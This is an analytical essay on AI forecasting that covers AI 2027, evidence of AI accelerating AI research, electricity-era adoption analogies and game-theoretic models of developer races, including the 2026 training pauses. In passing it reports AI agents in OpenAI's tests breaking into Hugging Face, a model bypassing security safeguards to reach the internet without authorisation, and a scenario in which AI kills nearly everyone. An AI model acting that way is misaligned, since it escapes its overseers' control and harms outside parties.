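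The model supports Yudkowsky's claim that there is a threshold, but not his claim about speed. With λ − β at 0.2, well above the threshold, the first thousandfold improvement still takes nearly six years. With λ − β at 0.02, it takes 9.4 years, which is hard to tell from steady growth. A nuclear chain reaction is fast because each generation of neutrons lasts a tiny fraction of a second. A generation of AI research takes much longer, because it includes having an idea, testing it and training a new model. The supposedly narrow range of values that gives steady growth is therefore fairly wide for anyone forecasting only a decade ahead.

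The ratio of λ to β can be estimated from history. If g is steady, the effect of growing research input must exactly offset the rising difficulty, so λ/β equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. Cunningham and colleagues take both A and R to be roughly tripling each year, which gives a ratio of 1, the borderline between acceleration and slowdown.

### Computers, experiments and other brakes

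AI can supply only some of what research needs, a limit the simple model leaves out by assuming that research input rises as fast as software efficiency. If researchers spend six weeks of a ten-week project waiting for experiments to run, an AI that does the other four weeks of work instantly cuts the project to six weeks, making it only 1.7 times as fast. An even better AI can't cut it further unless it finds a way to run fewer or smaller experiments.

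The need for computing power to run experiments could slow this process considerably. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on final training runs. The rest went on experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. But this doesn't prove that experiments are the bottleneck, because a more capable researcher may learn more from each one. Economists have used changes in the relative price of labour and experimental computing to estimate how far the first can replace the second, but their results were inconclusive.

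AI may also help with some parts of the software much more than others. For example, if two necessary steps each use half the computing power in training, and AI cuts one step's use to almost nothing, overall efficiency roughly doubles, but further improvements to that step add very little. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with tasks where a program can easily check whether a change worked, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with choosing a new model design.

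Research could speed up without other kinds of work speeding up as much. An AI that excels at optimising code may quickly get better at it, while progress on tasks that nobody can score automatically continues at its old pace. The dangers could also grow unevenly. For example, AI might get better at breaking into computers faster than at manipulating governments, because only the first is easy to check automatically.

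Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which are used to build better AI. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their main calculation because it is slower than the software loop. It could sustain acceleration even if the software loop alone would stall, as long as power supply, chip production and investment grow fast enough.

### AI 2027

The best-known forecast built on this mechanism is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. Kokotajlo had previously worked at OpenAI and ran a small nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. The scenario describes month by month how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses each AI system to help develop the next. Its supporting forecasts express the resulting speedup as a multiplier. A multiplier of 5 means that researchers using AI make as much progress on algorithms in one month as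 they would in five months without it.

| Date in the scenario | Milestone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | AI does all the coding of the best human engineers, faster and more cheaply | 5 |
| August 2027 | AI matches the best human AI researchers at all their work | 25 |
| November 2027 | AI is far better than any human at AI research | 250 |
| December 2027 | AI is far better than any human at every mental task | 2,000 |

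The story then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps going because a Chinese rival is close behind, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and switches to a system that people can monitor more easily. AI 2027 presented 2027 as the most likely year for the key milestones. Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and some of his co-authors expected them later, so the title was not a prediction that everything would happen by 2027.

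The scenario combines two forecasts that need different evidence. The first, of when AI will take over the coding, relies heavily on METR's trend in time horizons. The second, of how fast progress will go after that, can't be based on a trend because nothing like it has happened. It comes from thinking through how much each kind of AI researcher would speed up the work.

In June 2025 a physicist writing as titotal published a long critique of the model behind the coding date. It mainly criticized the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. The model gave substantial weight to this assumption, under which the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the current doubling time, regardless of the horizon's current length.

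If the model's doubling time starts at five months, AI with a horizon of 15 minutes reaches 20,000 hours in 41 months, and AI with a horizon of 15 seconds reaches it in 45. A starting horizon sixty times shorter therefore delays the result by only four months, whereas with a constant doubling time the delay would be about two and a half years. The model's output depended much more on the assumed shape of the curve than on what AI could do in 2025. Titotal added that the curve fitted METR's past data poorly and that the authors had given little argument for it.

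The authors accepted several of the corrections and revised the model. They continued to defend the accelerating curve, mainly by arguing that a system with the skills to do a year-long task probably needs few new ones to do a ten-year task. This is a reasonable argument for acceleration, but it doesn't justify the particular figure of 10%. In December 2025 they published a replacement model, which put the full automation of coding about three years later than the original had. They said that most of the difference came from expecting AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding, and this speedup is the part of the forecast with the least data behind it.

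In early 2026, the authors compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. They estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted, and judged most of the qualitative ones to be on schedule. If the whole scenario unfolded at 65% of the predicted pace, the March 2027 milestone would move to about March 2028 and the December 2027 milestone to about May 2029.

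This is a good result compared with most dated forecasts of technology, though the forecasters chose which predictions to grade and how. It also tests the easier part of the scenario, which for 2025 mostly assumed that existing trends would continue, with little help from AI in research. A forecaster who entirely rejected the idea that AI would speed up AI research could have made similar predictions for that year.

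### Evidence from 2026

Researchers can now look directly for evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but most of the data comes from the companies that build the systems or from their employees.

| Measure | Result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain that technical workers report in a METR survey | 1.4 to 2 times | Workers' own estimates |
| Productivity gain in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 times | Staff's own estimates |
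| Code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic | About 8 times as much in mid-2026 as in 2024 | The company's own count |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing that runs coding agents | Up 100-fold in six months | The company's own count |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | The company's own rating, made with its own models |

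Self-reports of productivity can be badly wrong. In 2025 METR ran a randomised experiment with 16 experienced programmers, who believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster when they had taken 19% longer. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the result no longer shows whether AI helps, but it is still a good reason to doubt people's estimates of how much it helps. Counting lines of code is more objective, but engineers who write eight times as much code with AI may not make eight times as many discoveries.

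The figures in the last row come from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, which counts work that Claude leads under human supervision. Anthropic also looked for a change in the overall pace of progress and found no sustained doubling. The two findings are compatible, because if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The share would have to reach 50% for this effect alone to double the pace.

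Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain acceleration without more people or computers. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into a single scale, and estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If λ/β is 1, each doubling of efficiency must also double research productivity to keep progress from slowing, which requires a productivity gain of about 15% per point. From engineers' reports, they estimate that the actual gain since coding agents appeared has been about 9% per point, so doubling efficiency raises research productivity by only about half.

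They therefore think AI is probably not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration, though they find that the feedback is getting stronger and don't rule out one starting soon. They call the calculation rough. For example, they cite several estimates of how fast software efficiency grows, and each gives a different threshold if research input triples every year.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | λ/β | Gain needed per point |
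|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

On the highest estimate, a gain of 9% is already enough. But companies have been putting large amounts of computing power into coding agents, so research input may be growing much faster than threefold. If it grows sixfold, the threshold in the last row rises to 12%, and 9% is no longer enough. The 9% figure comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity and depends on the logarithm of the reported gain. If engineers report a fourfold gain when the true gain is twofold, the figure should be about half as large.

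Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In a September 2026 essay, he asked where the intelligence explosion was and read OpenAI's results on its researchers' real tasks as flat. That reading fits the 80% time horizon implied by OpenAI's figures, but not the 50% horizon, which more than doubled. In AI research, the 50% horizon matters more for speeding up code, where a test reveals failure at once, than for deciding which large experiment to run next.

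METR's shorter doubling times since 2024 don't show whether AI is speeding up AI research either, because companies also spent far more on computing over the same period. Only the companies have the information to tell how much of the progress came from extra computers and how much from faster research. Cunningham and colleagues list what the companies could publish without revealing trade secrets, including how they divide their research budgets among people, experiments and AI agents. The cheapest item on the list is a survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

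## Electricity and the forecast of slow AI adoption

Even if AI research speeds up, hospitals, law firms and factories will still have to put the systems to use. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) expect this to take decades, as it did for electricity and other technologies with many uses. This is a typical-situation forecast drawn from history. Like one of Helmer and Rescher's quasi-laws, it can still hold despite an exception that someone can explain.

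### Why factories took forty years to electrify

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David replied that people could have said the same about electricity in 1900. Thomas Edison had introduced central power stations in the early 1880s, but by 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and most factories still ran on steam.

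| Year | Electric motors' share of mechanical power in US factories |
|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 0.5% |
| 1899 | About 5% |
| 1904 | 11% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% |

The first three figures come from David's *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), and the last two from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003). Devine (1983) called the shift to electricity perhaps the most rapid and complete transition in energy use, even though it looks slow.

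Most of the benefit of electricity came late. Manufacturers' total factor productivity, their output relative to the labour and capital they use, grew by 0.2% a year from 1909 to 1919 and by 5.3% a year from 1919 to 1929. David and Wright found that growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industries, which suggests a common cause.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. At first, most owners added electric motors to this system, with each motor turning a shaft for a group of machines. The larger gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order the work required and alter one department without stopping the whole plant. The building could be light and have a single storey because it no longer had to support the shafts. But getting all these benefits usually meant building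 a new factory.

An owner with a working steam plant had little reason to rebuild for electricity. Suppose a batch of cloth costs $10 to make in an existing steam mill. In a new electric mill it costs $7, plus $5 towards the building and motors, for a total of $12. The established owner therefore keeps the steam engine. Someone starting a business has to pay for a building anyway and may well choose electricity. If cheaper power cuts the electric mill's running cost to $4, the total falls to $9 and even the established owner should rebuild.

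Electricity prices fell sharply after about 1914, as large regional power companies replaced generators inside factories. Relative to prices, industrial workers earned 50–70% more per hour after 1920 than a decade earlier, largely because mass immigration from Europe had ended. These higher wages gave factory owners another reason to reorganise. David linked about half of the acceleration in productivity to the spread of electric motors, and David and Wright consider a purely technological explanation inadequate.

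Other countries electrified at different speeds. By 1930 Japan had electrified its factories more completely than the United States, partly because many small workshops had never owned a steam engine and went straight from hand tools to electric motors. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933 and had caught up by the end of the 1930s. These cases support David's explanation, since electrification went faster where owners had less old equipment to write off or could copy a finished design. They also show that electrification did not have to take as long as it did in the United States.

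David expected computers to follow a similar course. US labour productivity growth rose from about 1.5% a year in the two decades before 1995 to around 3% in the decade after, and then fell back. This was the surge David had hoped for, but it was weaker than the one in American factories in the 1920s, and his account gave no way to predict when it would start or how long it would last.

### Four stages

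Narayanan and Kapoor generalise from such cases by dividing the path from a new AI method to its effects on society into four stages. The examples below come from slides by Narayanan. Most of the obstacles come from the essay and from a September 2025 guide in the pair's newsletter, which is also called AI as Normal Technology.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd into popular ideas, and some knowledge requires slow experiments on people |
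| Products | An AI code editor | A capable model isn't yet a reliable product |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | People have to learn what the product is good for |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Organisations, professions and laws have to change, often together |

If the last stage is the slowest, speeding up the first does little to shorten the total time. Suppose the four stages take one, two, five and twelve years, for a total of twenty. Making the first stage ten times faster saves less than a year, while making the last stage twice as fast saves six.

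Narayanan and Kapoor think safety concerns already slow adoption wherever mistakes can do serious harm. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had done well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. In the newsletter, they add that American air traffic control still uses technology from the mid-twentieth century, although everyone can see the problems this delay causes.

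Their forecast doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. They thought it strange that people became more sympathetic to their view after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, and said that a breakthrough the next day shouldn't have made anyone less sympathetic. METR's chart therefore isn't a test of the forecast, but data on how people use AI can be. They also call the core of their thesis almost tautological, and it is hard to dispute that AI has to be used before it changes most people's work. But their claim that this will take decades could turn out to be false.

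### Does the same mechanism operate?

Like electricity, AI has uses in almost every industry and has had a small early effect on productivity, but this doesn't show that AI will spread slowly. In an earlier version of his paper, David (1989) warned that the analogy between electricity and information technology would have many limitations if taken very literally. A forecaster who relies on the analogy has to show that what delayed factory owners will also delay the users of AI.

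One cause of electricity's slow adoption is largely absent for AI, because a company can subscribe to a chatbot without tearing down its buildings. Another cause, the need to redesign how people work, does seem to remain. For example, an insurer that uses AI to read claims in seconds gains little if every claim still waits a week for a manager's signature. It has to decide who may approve what, retrain its staff and perhaps persuade a regulator. In the process, its existing procedures and its employees' skills lose their value.

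McElheran and colleagues (2025) offer some direct evidence from a study of industrial AI in 2017–2021. Firms tended to suffer losses soon after adopting it, and the size of the losses varied with a firm's age, strategy and practices. We would expect this if firms have to reorganise before they benefit. However, the data predate ChatGPT, which is much easier to start using than a system for running a production line.

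A small early effect could also mean that people have overrated AI. David's 2000 paper lists overrated computers as one of three explanations for Solow's puzzle, along with faulty statistics and a slow transition. We know in hindsight that a productivity surge followed electricity's slow start, but other technologies that people once thought would transform the economy, such as nuclear power, never produced a surge. Weak productivity figures for AI therefore don't by themselves support the comparison with electricity.

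### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, responded in the summer of 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which argues that the most aggressive adopters, rather than the most cautious, will set the pace of adoption. Its example is the social network X, whose chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an update and posted abuse for hours. The company took Grok down and then restored it, and millions of people kept using it.

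The reply also argues that sepsis predictors are a poor guide to how quickly language models will be adopted, because hospitals had to buy the predictors, install them and train doctors to use them. Anyone can ask a language model a question, much as a lawyer might ask a paralegal, and many people do so without their employer's permission. In surveys the reply cites, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, 62% of programmers used AI for coding, and the share of legal professionals using AI had risen from 19% to 79% in a year.

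Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer the whole reply point by point, because they thought the two sides would talk past each other. They did respond on adoption, arguing that "deployment is not diffusion", because giving millions of people access to a system doesn't mean that they use it much or for important work. They cited an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often just to transcribe notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. They also noted that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose its "thinking" models on a given day, almost a year after OpenAI released the first one.

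That last figure is also evidence against slow adoption. GPT-5 began switching to longer reasoning automatically, and within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported that daily use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. A power company could not have installed individual motors in a factory overnight. Some of the delay in AI adoption is therefore much easier to remove than the delay David described, although people who use a better model don't necessarily reorganise their work around it.

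The two sides also disagree about how to measure AI's importance. Narayanan and Kapoor cited an August 2024 study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. The AI Futures Project replied that hours can be a misleading measure, since a government official could get a tariff formula from a chatbot in one session and affect all of world trade. This objection is fair for decisions by powerful people, but hours are a more reasonable measure for the output of a whole economy, which comes mostly from many routine tasks.

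Their most important disagreement is about who has to adopt AI. In the AI 2027 scenario, the adopters that matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are lightly regulated and good at using their own products, so they face few of the usual obstacles. The reply concedes that factories would be slower, but expects superintelligent systems to help remove the obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that improving a system's design cannot overcome limits outside the system. They admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. Their essay also leaves out military uses, so it makes no forecast about one of the three key adopters.

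Adoption matters less for some risks than for economic benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that both risks and benefits arise mainly when people deploy AI, rather than when companies develop it. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in OpenAI's own tests, so the damage did not depend on customers adopting them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that better isolation would have prevented the break-in, which fits their view that external controls matter more than a system's own values. Developers would still need those controls before the slow stages of adoption begin.

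### What the adoption figures show

The US Census Bureau surveys 1.2 million businesses in rotation, asking a sixth of them every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In November 2025 it changed the question from using AI "in producing goods or services" to using it in any business function. In the table, the results for the old question come from Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, and those for the new question come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Two more results come from the consulting firm McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, and two from a Goldman Sachs survey described in The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). OpenAI announced the ChatGPT figures itself.

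| What was counted | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI to produce goods or services | 3–5%, depending on firm size (late 2023) | 7–13% (September 2025) |
| US firms using AI in any business function | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (September–October 2026) |
| Firms with over $1 billion in revenue that were scaling up AI agents | 27% (2025) | 40% (2026) |
| Firms reporting any effect of AI on earnings | About the same (2025) | 37% (2026) |
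| Graduates of a Goldman Sachs small-business programme who used AI | 56% (2024) | 86% (August 2026) |
| Those who had fully integrated it into their core operations | – | 15% (August 2026) |
| People using ChatGPT each week | 100 million (November 2023) | 800 million (October 2025) |

The two Census series can't be joined, because much of the jump between them comes from the new wording. Even within a single series, a short period can be misleading. Willison recalls a widely shared chart from September 2025 that appeared to show AI use falling among large companies. By October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI under the new wording, and the share was still rising.

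ChatGPT's growth is also hard to interpret. In their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor dismissed the famous chart of its first 100 million users because it covered only two months, and pointed out that growth then slowed sharply. But OpenAI reported that weekly users rose from 400 million to 800 million between February and October 2025. A weekly user may have sent only one message that week. "How People Use ChatGPT" (2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists, also found that over 70% of messages were unrelated to work.

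At the past year's pace, half of US firms would be using AI in some business function by late 2029, or about a year earlier if the share follows an S-curve rather than a straight line. Factory motors took around twenty years to get from 5% to 50%. But this comparison exaggerates how much faster AI is spreading, because David measured the motors' share of all mechanical power, whereas the Census Bureau may count a firm as a user even if only a few employees occasionally use a chatbot. The equivalent measure for electricity would be the share of factories with at least one motor.

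Surveys that ask how much firms use AI, and with what results, fit David's account better. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, a much higher share than in the Census data, which cover only US businesses and are based on a different question. Yet the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which is less than half a percent a year.

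Software development should be one of the easiest fields for AI to affect, because programmers adopted it early and can distribute their work instantly. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's September 2026 article on their work. Downloads did not rise correspondingly. If coding had been the main constraint, releases should have risen far more. The rest of the work, such as deciding what to build, testing it and finding users, seems to have become the constraint, much as old factory layouts limited the benefit of electric motors.

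So far, people and firms have started using AI faster than factories adopted electric motors, but most firms have seen little benefit. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account better than a forecast that access alone would quickly transform the economy. But it doesn't refute the AI Futures Project's forecast that the largest effects will come only after AI has taken over AI research.

### Choosing the reference class

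The forecast also depends on which earlier technologies count as similar. David estimated that electric motors took 25 years to go from about 0.5% to 38% of factory power, and that computers took 18 years to make the same rise as a share of the services that businesses get from all their equipment. If AI accounted for 0.5% of working hours in August 2024, the low end of the estimate, it would reach 38% in 2049 at the pace of motors and in 2042 at the pace of computers. Starting from the high end, 3.5%, would bring the 2049 date forward by roughly eight years. David warned that the computer figures allow for improvements in quality and the motor figures do not, so part of the seven-year difference may come from how the two were measured.

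A forecaster can't determine how quickly AI will be adopted by averaging many past cases. David and Wright worry that economists have listed so many "general purpose technologies", from the waterwheel to the laser, that history may be too short to contain that many separate revolutions. Several of these technologies overlap, and economists would rarely list one that failed. It is more useful to ask whether AI has the features that slowed the adoption of earlier technologies.

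| Feature of AI | Effect on adoption | In the same class as electricity? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers deliver it through software that people already have | Removes most of the cost of replacing equipment | No |
| Employees can start using it without their employer's approval | Avoids slow purchasing decisions | No |
| Most large gains require new ways of organising work | Delays benefits until firms have reorganised | Yes |
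| Mistakes are costly in fields such as medicine | Requires testing, approval and someone to take responsibility | Yes |
| Physical work requires robots and altered buildings | Restores the cost of replacing equipment | Yes |
| It may be able to plan and carry out the reorganisation itself | Could shorten the slowest stage | No, if it works |

The last feature matters most, because an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related point that when machines replaced muscle, people moved to work that used their brains, and it isn't clear what they would move to if machines replaced those too. AI systems can already write training material and connect old databases to new programs. But reorganising a hospital also means getting doctors, insurers and regulators to agree, and their disagreements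 are often about money or responsibility, which better planning can't always resolve. AI is therefore likely to shorten this stage by different amounts in different industries, but not to eliminate it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast would look much weaker if US labour productivity grew by 4% or more a year for several years before the early 2030s, which would be faster than during the computer boom. It would also look much weaker if established hospitals or insurers handed whole departments to AI within a year or two of a system becoming capable of the work. If new firms built around AI quickly drove out old ones, the forecast that adoption will take decades would be wrong, but David's explanation would still hold, because new firms have no existing investments to write off.

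Slow adoption today is only weak evidence against the AI Futures Project's main forecast, because that forecast is conditional on AI automating research. If AI companies did automate research, and two or three years later firms were still taking up AI at about eight percentage points a year and productivity was still growing at its usual rate, the claim that superintelligent systems can overcome the obstacles to their own adoption would look wrong. The claim about aggressive adopters can be tested sooner, because if it is right, firms that use AI most heavily should already be pulling ahead of similar firms that use it cautiously. McKinsey's figures are weak evidence against it, because the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, even though many more large firms were scaling up agents.

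## The race between AI developers

Developers decide how quickly to build AI and how carefully to test it, while customers largely decide how quickly it spreads. A common forecast is that competition will make developers careless, even if none of them wants to be. This forecast is a situational analysis in Popper's sense, based on what the developers want and believe rather than on a trend.

### How the race model works

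In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) express the forecast as a mathematical model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random from between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

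A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

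s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams and more enmity both make s lower. A large μ makes it higher, because the teams then differ so much in ability that skimping on precautions rarely changes who wins.

If each team knows its own capability, the weaker ones take more risks to catch up. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. A more cautious leader would give the second team a reason to drop enough precautions to overtake it. The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ = 2.

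| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capabilities | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know more. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that real AI teams knew almost nothing, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Since then, everyone has learned roughly who is ahead from public tests. According to the model, that change alone could raise the risk between two bitter rivals from zero to 42%.

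The model is useful for showing which changes would raise or lower the risk, but these percentages are not forecasts. Nobody can measure μ or e for real companies, and the model assumes a single race with one prize. It also assumes that precautions always slow developers down, although a developer whose agents attack another company may lose more time than better isolation would have taken.

### Two developers and one changed payoff

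A smaller example shows why developers might take risks that they all regret. Developers A and B each value their own success at 100, the other's success at 20 and a disaster at 0. A careful developer never causes a disaster, but a careless one, which cuts its precautions, does so 30% of the time. If only one developer is careless, it finishes first. Otherwise, each has an even chance of finishing first. In each cell of the table, A's average payoff comes first.

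| | B keeps its precautions | B cuts them |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its precautions | 60, 60 | 14, 70 |
| A cuts them | 70, 14 | 42, 42 |

If B is careful, A gets 70 by cutting and 60 by staying careful. If B cuts, A gets 42 by cutting and 14 by staying careful. A therefore does better by cutting whether or not B cuts, and the same is true for B. They both cut and get 42 each, though each would get 60 if both stayed careful.

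Now suppose that a regulator delays the product of any developer that cuts precautions while its rival keeps them, and that the delay reduces that developer's payoff by 20, from 70 to 50. If each developer expects the other to be careful, neither has a reason to cut precautions, so restraint is stable.

Both cutting is also stable, because a developer that expects its rival to cut gets 42 by cutting and only 14 by being careful. As in the bank run, the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. If A thinks B will be careful with probability q, being careful is worth 60q + 14(1 − q) to A, and cutting is worth 50q + 42(1 − q). Being careful is better only if q is above about 74%.

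A regulator therefore has to do more than threaten a penalty. The developers also need good evidence of each other's precautions, which an independent inspector could supply. The result that knowledge is dangerous concerned knowledge of capabilities, not precautions, so ideally the inspector would tell each company how careful its rival is but not how close that rival is to finishing.

### Arms races between states

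States have faced similar choices about weapons, with varied results. In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, the agencies put the Soviet force at only 10 to 25 launchers.

The United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1967 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans, and that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one. Better information would have slowed this race. The model does not cover this possibility because its teams either know the truth or know nothing, whereas the Americans falsely believed they were behind.

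The two countries also restrained another race. Each feared that it would need more missiles if the other built defences against them. In 1972 they agreed to limit such defences to two sites each, later reduced to one, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. It helped that missile defences need huge radars, which satellites can photograph. In 1983 the Americans found a forbidden Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, and the Soviet government eventually agreed to take it down.

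The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no system of inspection. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in that programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

Three selected cases can't show how often restraint succeeds, but they suggest that success depends heavily on whether each side can see what the other is doing, as the 74% threshold implies. AI is harder to monitor than radars but easier than germs, because a satellite can photograph a large data centre but can't show what its computers are training.

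### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. It dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to what the race model predicts, since a leader in the model can take only as many precautions as its lead allows.

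From the summer onwards, the race seemed to slow. In August OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the mood to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement. In September OpenAI halted training of its most powerful models after one bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

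Also in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom. He proposed three steps:

- Companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
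- Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that called for internal controls and outside auditors but cannot be enforced in court.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no security incident had prompted the delay. He called the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Lotz, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier"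 before using it to improve future models.

OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, defends competition between companies because it drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. But it proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

### What had changed since February

The developers had new evidence of the danger from their own systems. In the two-developer example, even without a regulator, being the only one to cut precautions stops being worthwhile once the chance of disaster exceeds 40%, because the average payoff falls below 60. Amodei's September essay cited the Hugging Face attack. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that more powerful agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months.

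The companies also came under pressure from their staff. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, links OpenAI's more cautious attitude to resignations and public warnings by former researchers. The race model treats each team as a single decision-maker, but a company that loses its best researchers by being careless also loses speed. Competition for staff is one way a "race to the top" might work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in the practices. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

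Finally, each company had more reason to expect its rivals to be careful, because the companies had made similar public promises and expected laws that would bind them all. Altman had discussed a joint voluntary pause with his staff in September, but such an agreement might count as illegal collusion. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether it would be legal, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. A law would remove that problem. Amodei wants Congress to start by requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

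The companies were still close together, and the leading American ones were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown but thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies might withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

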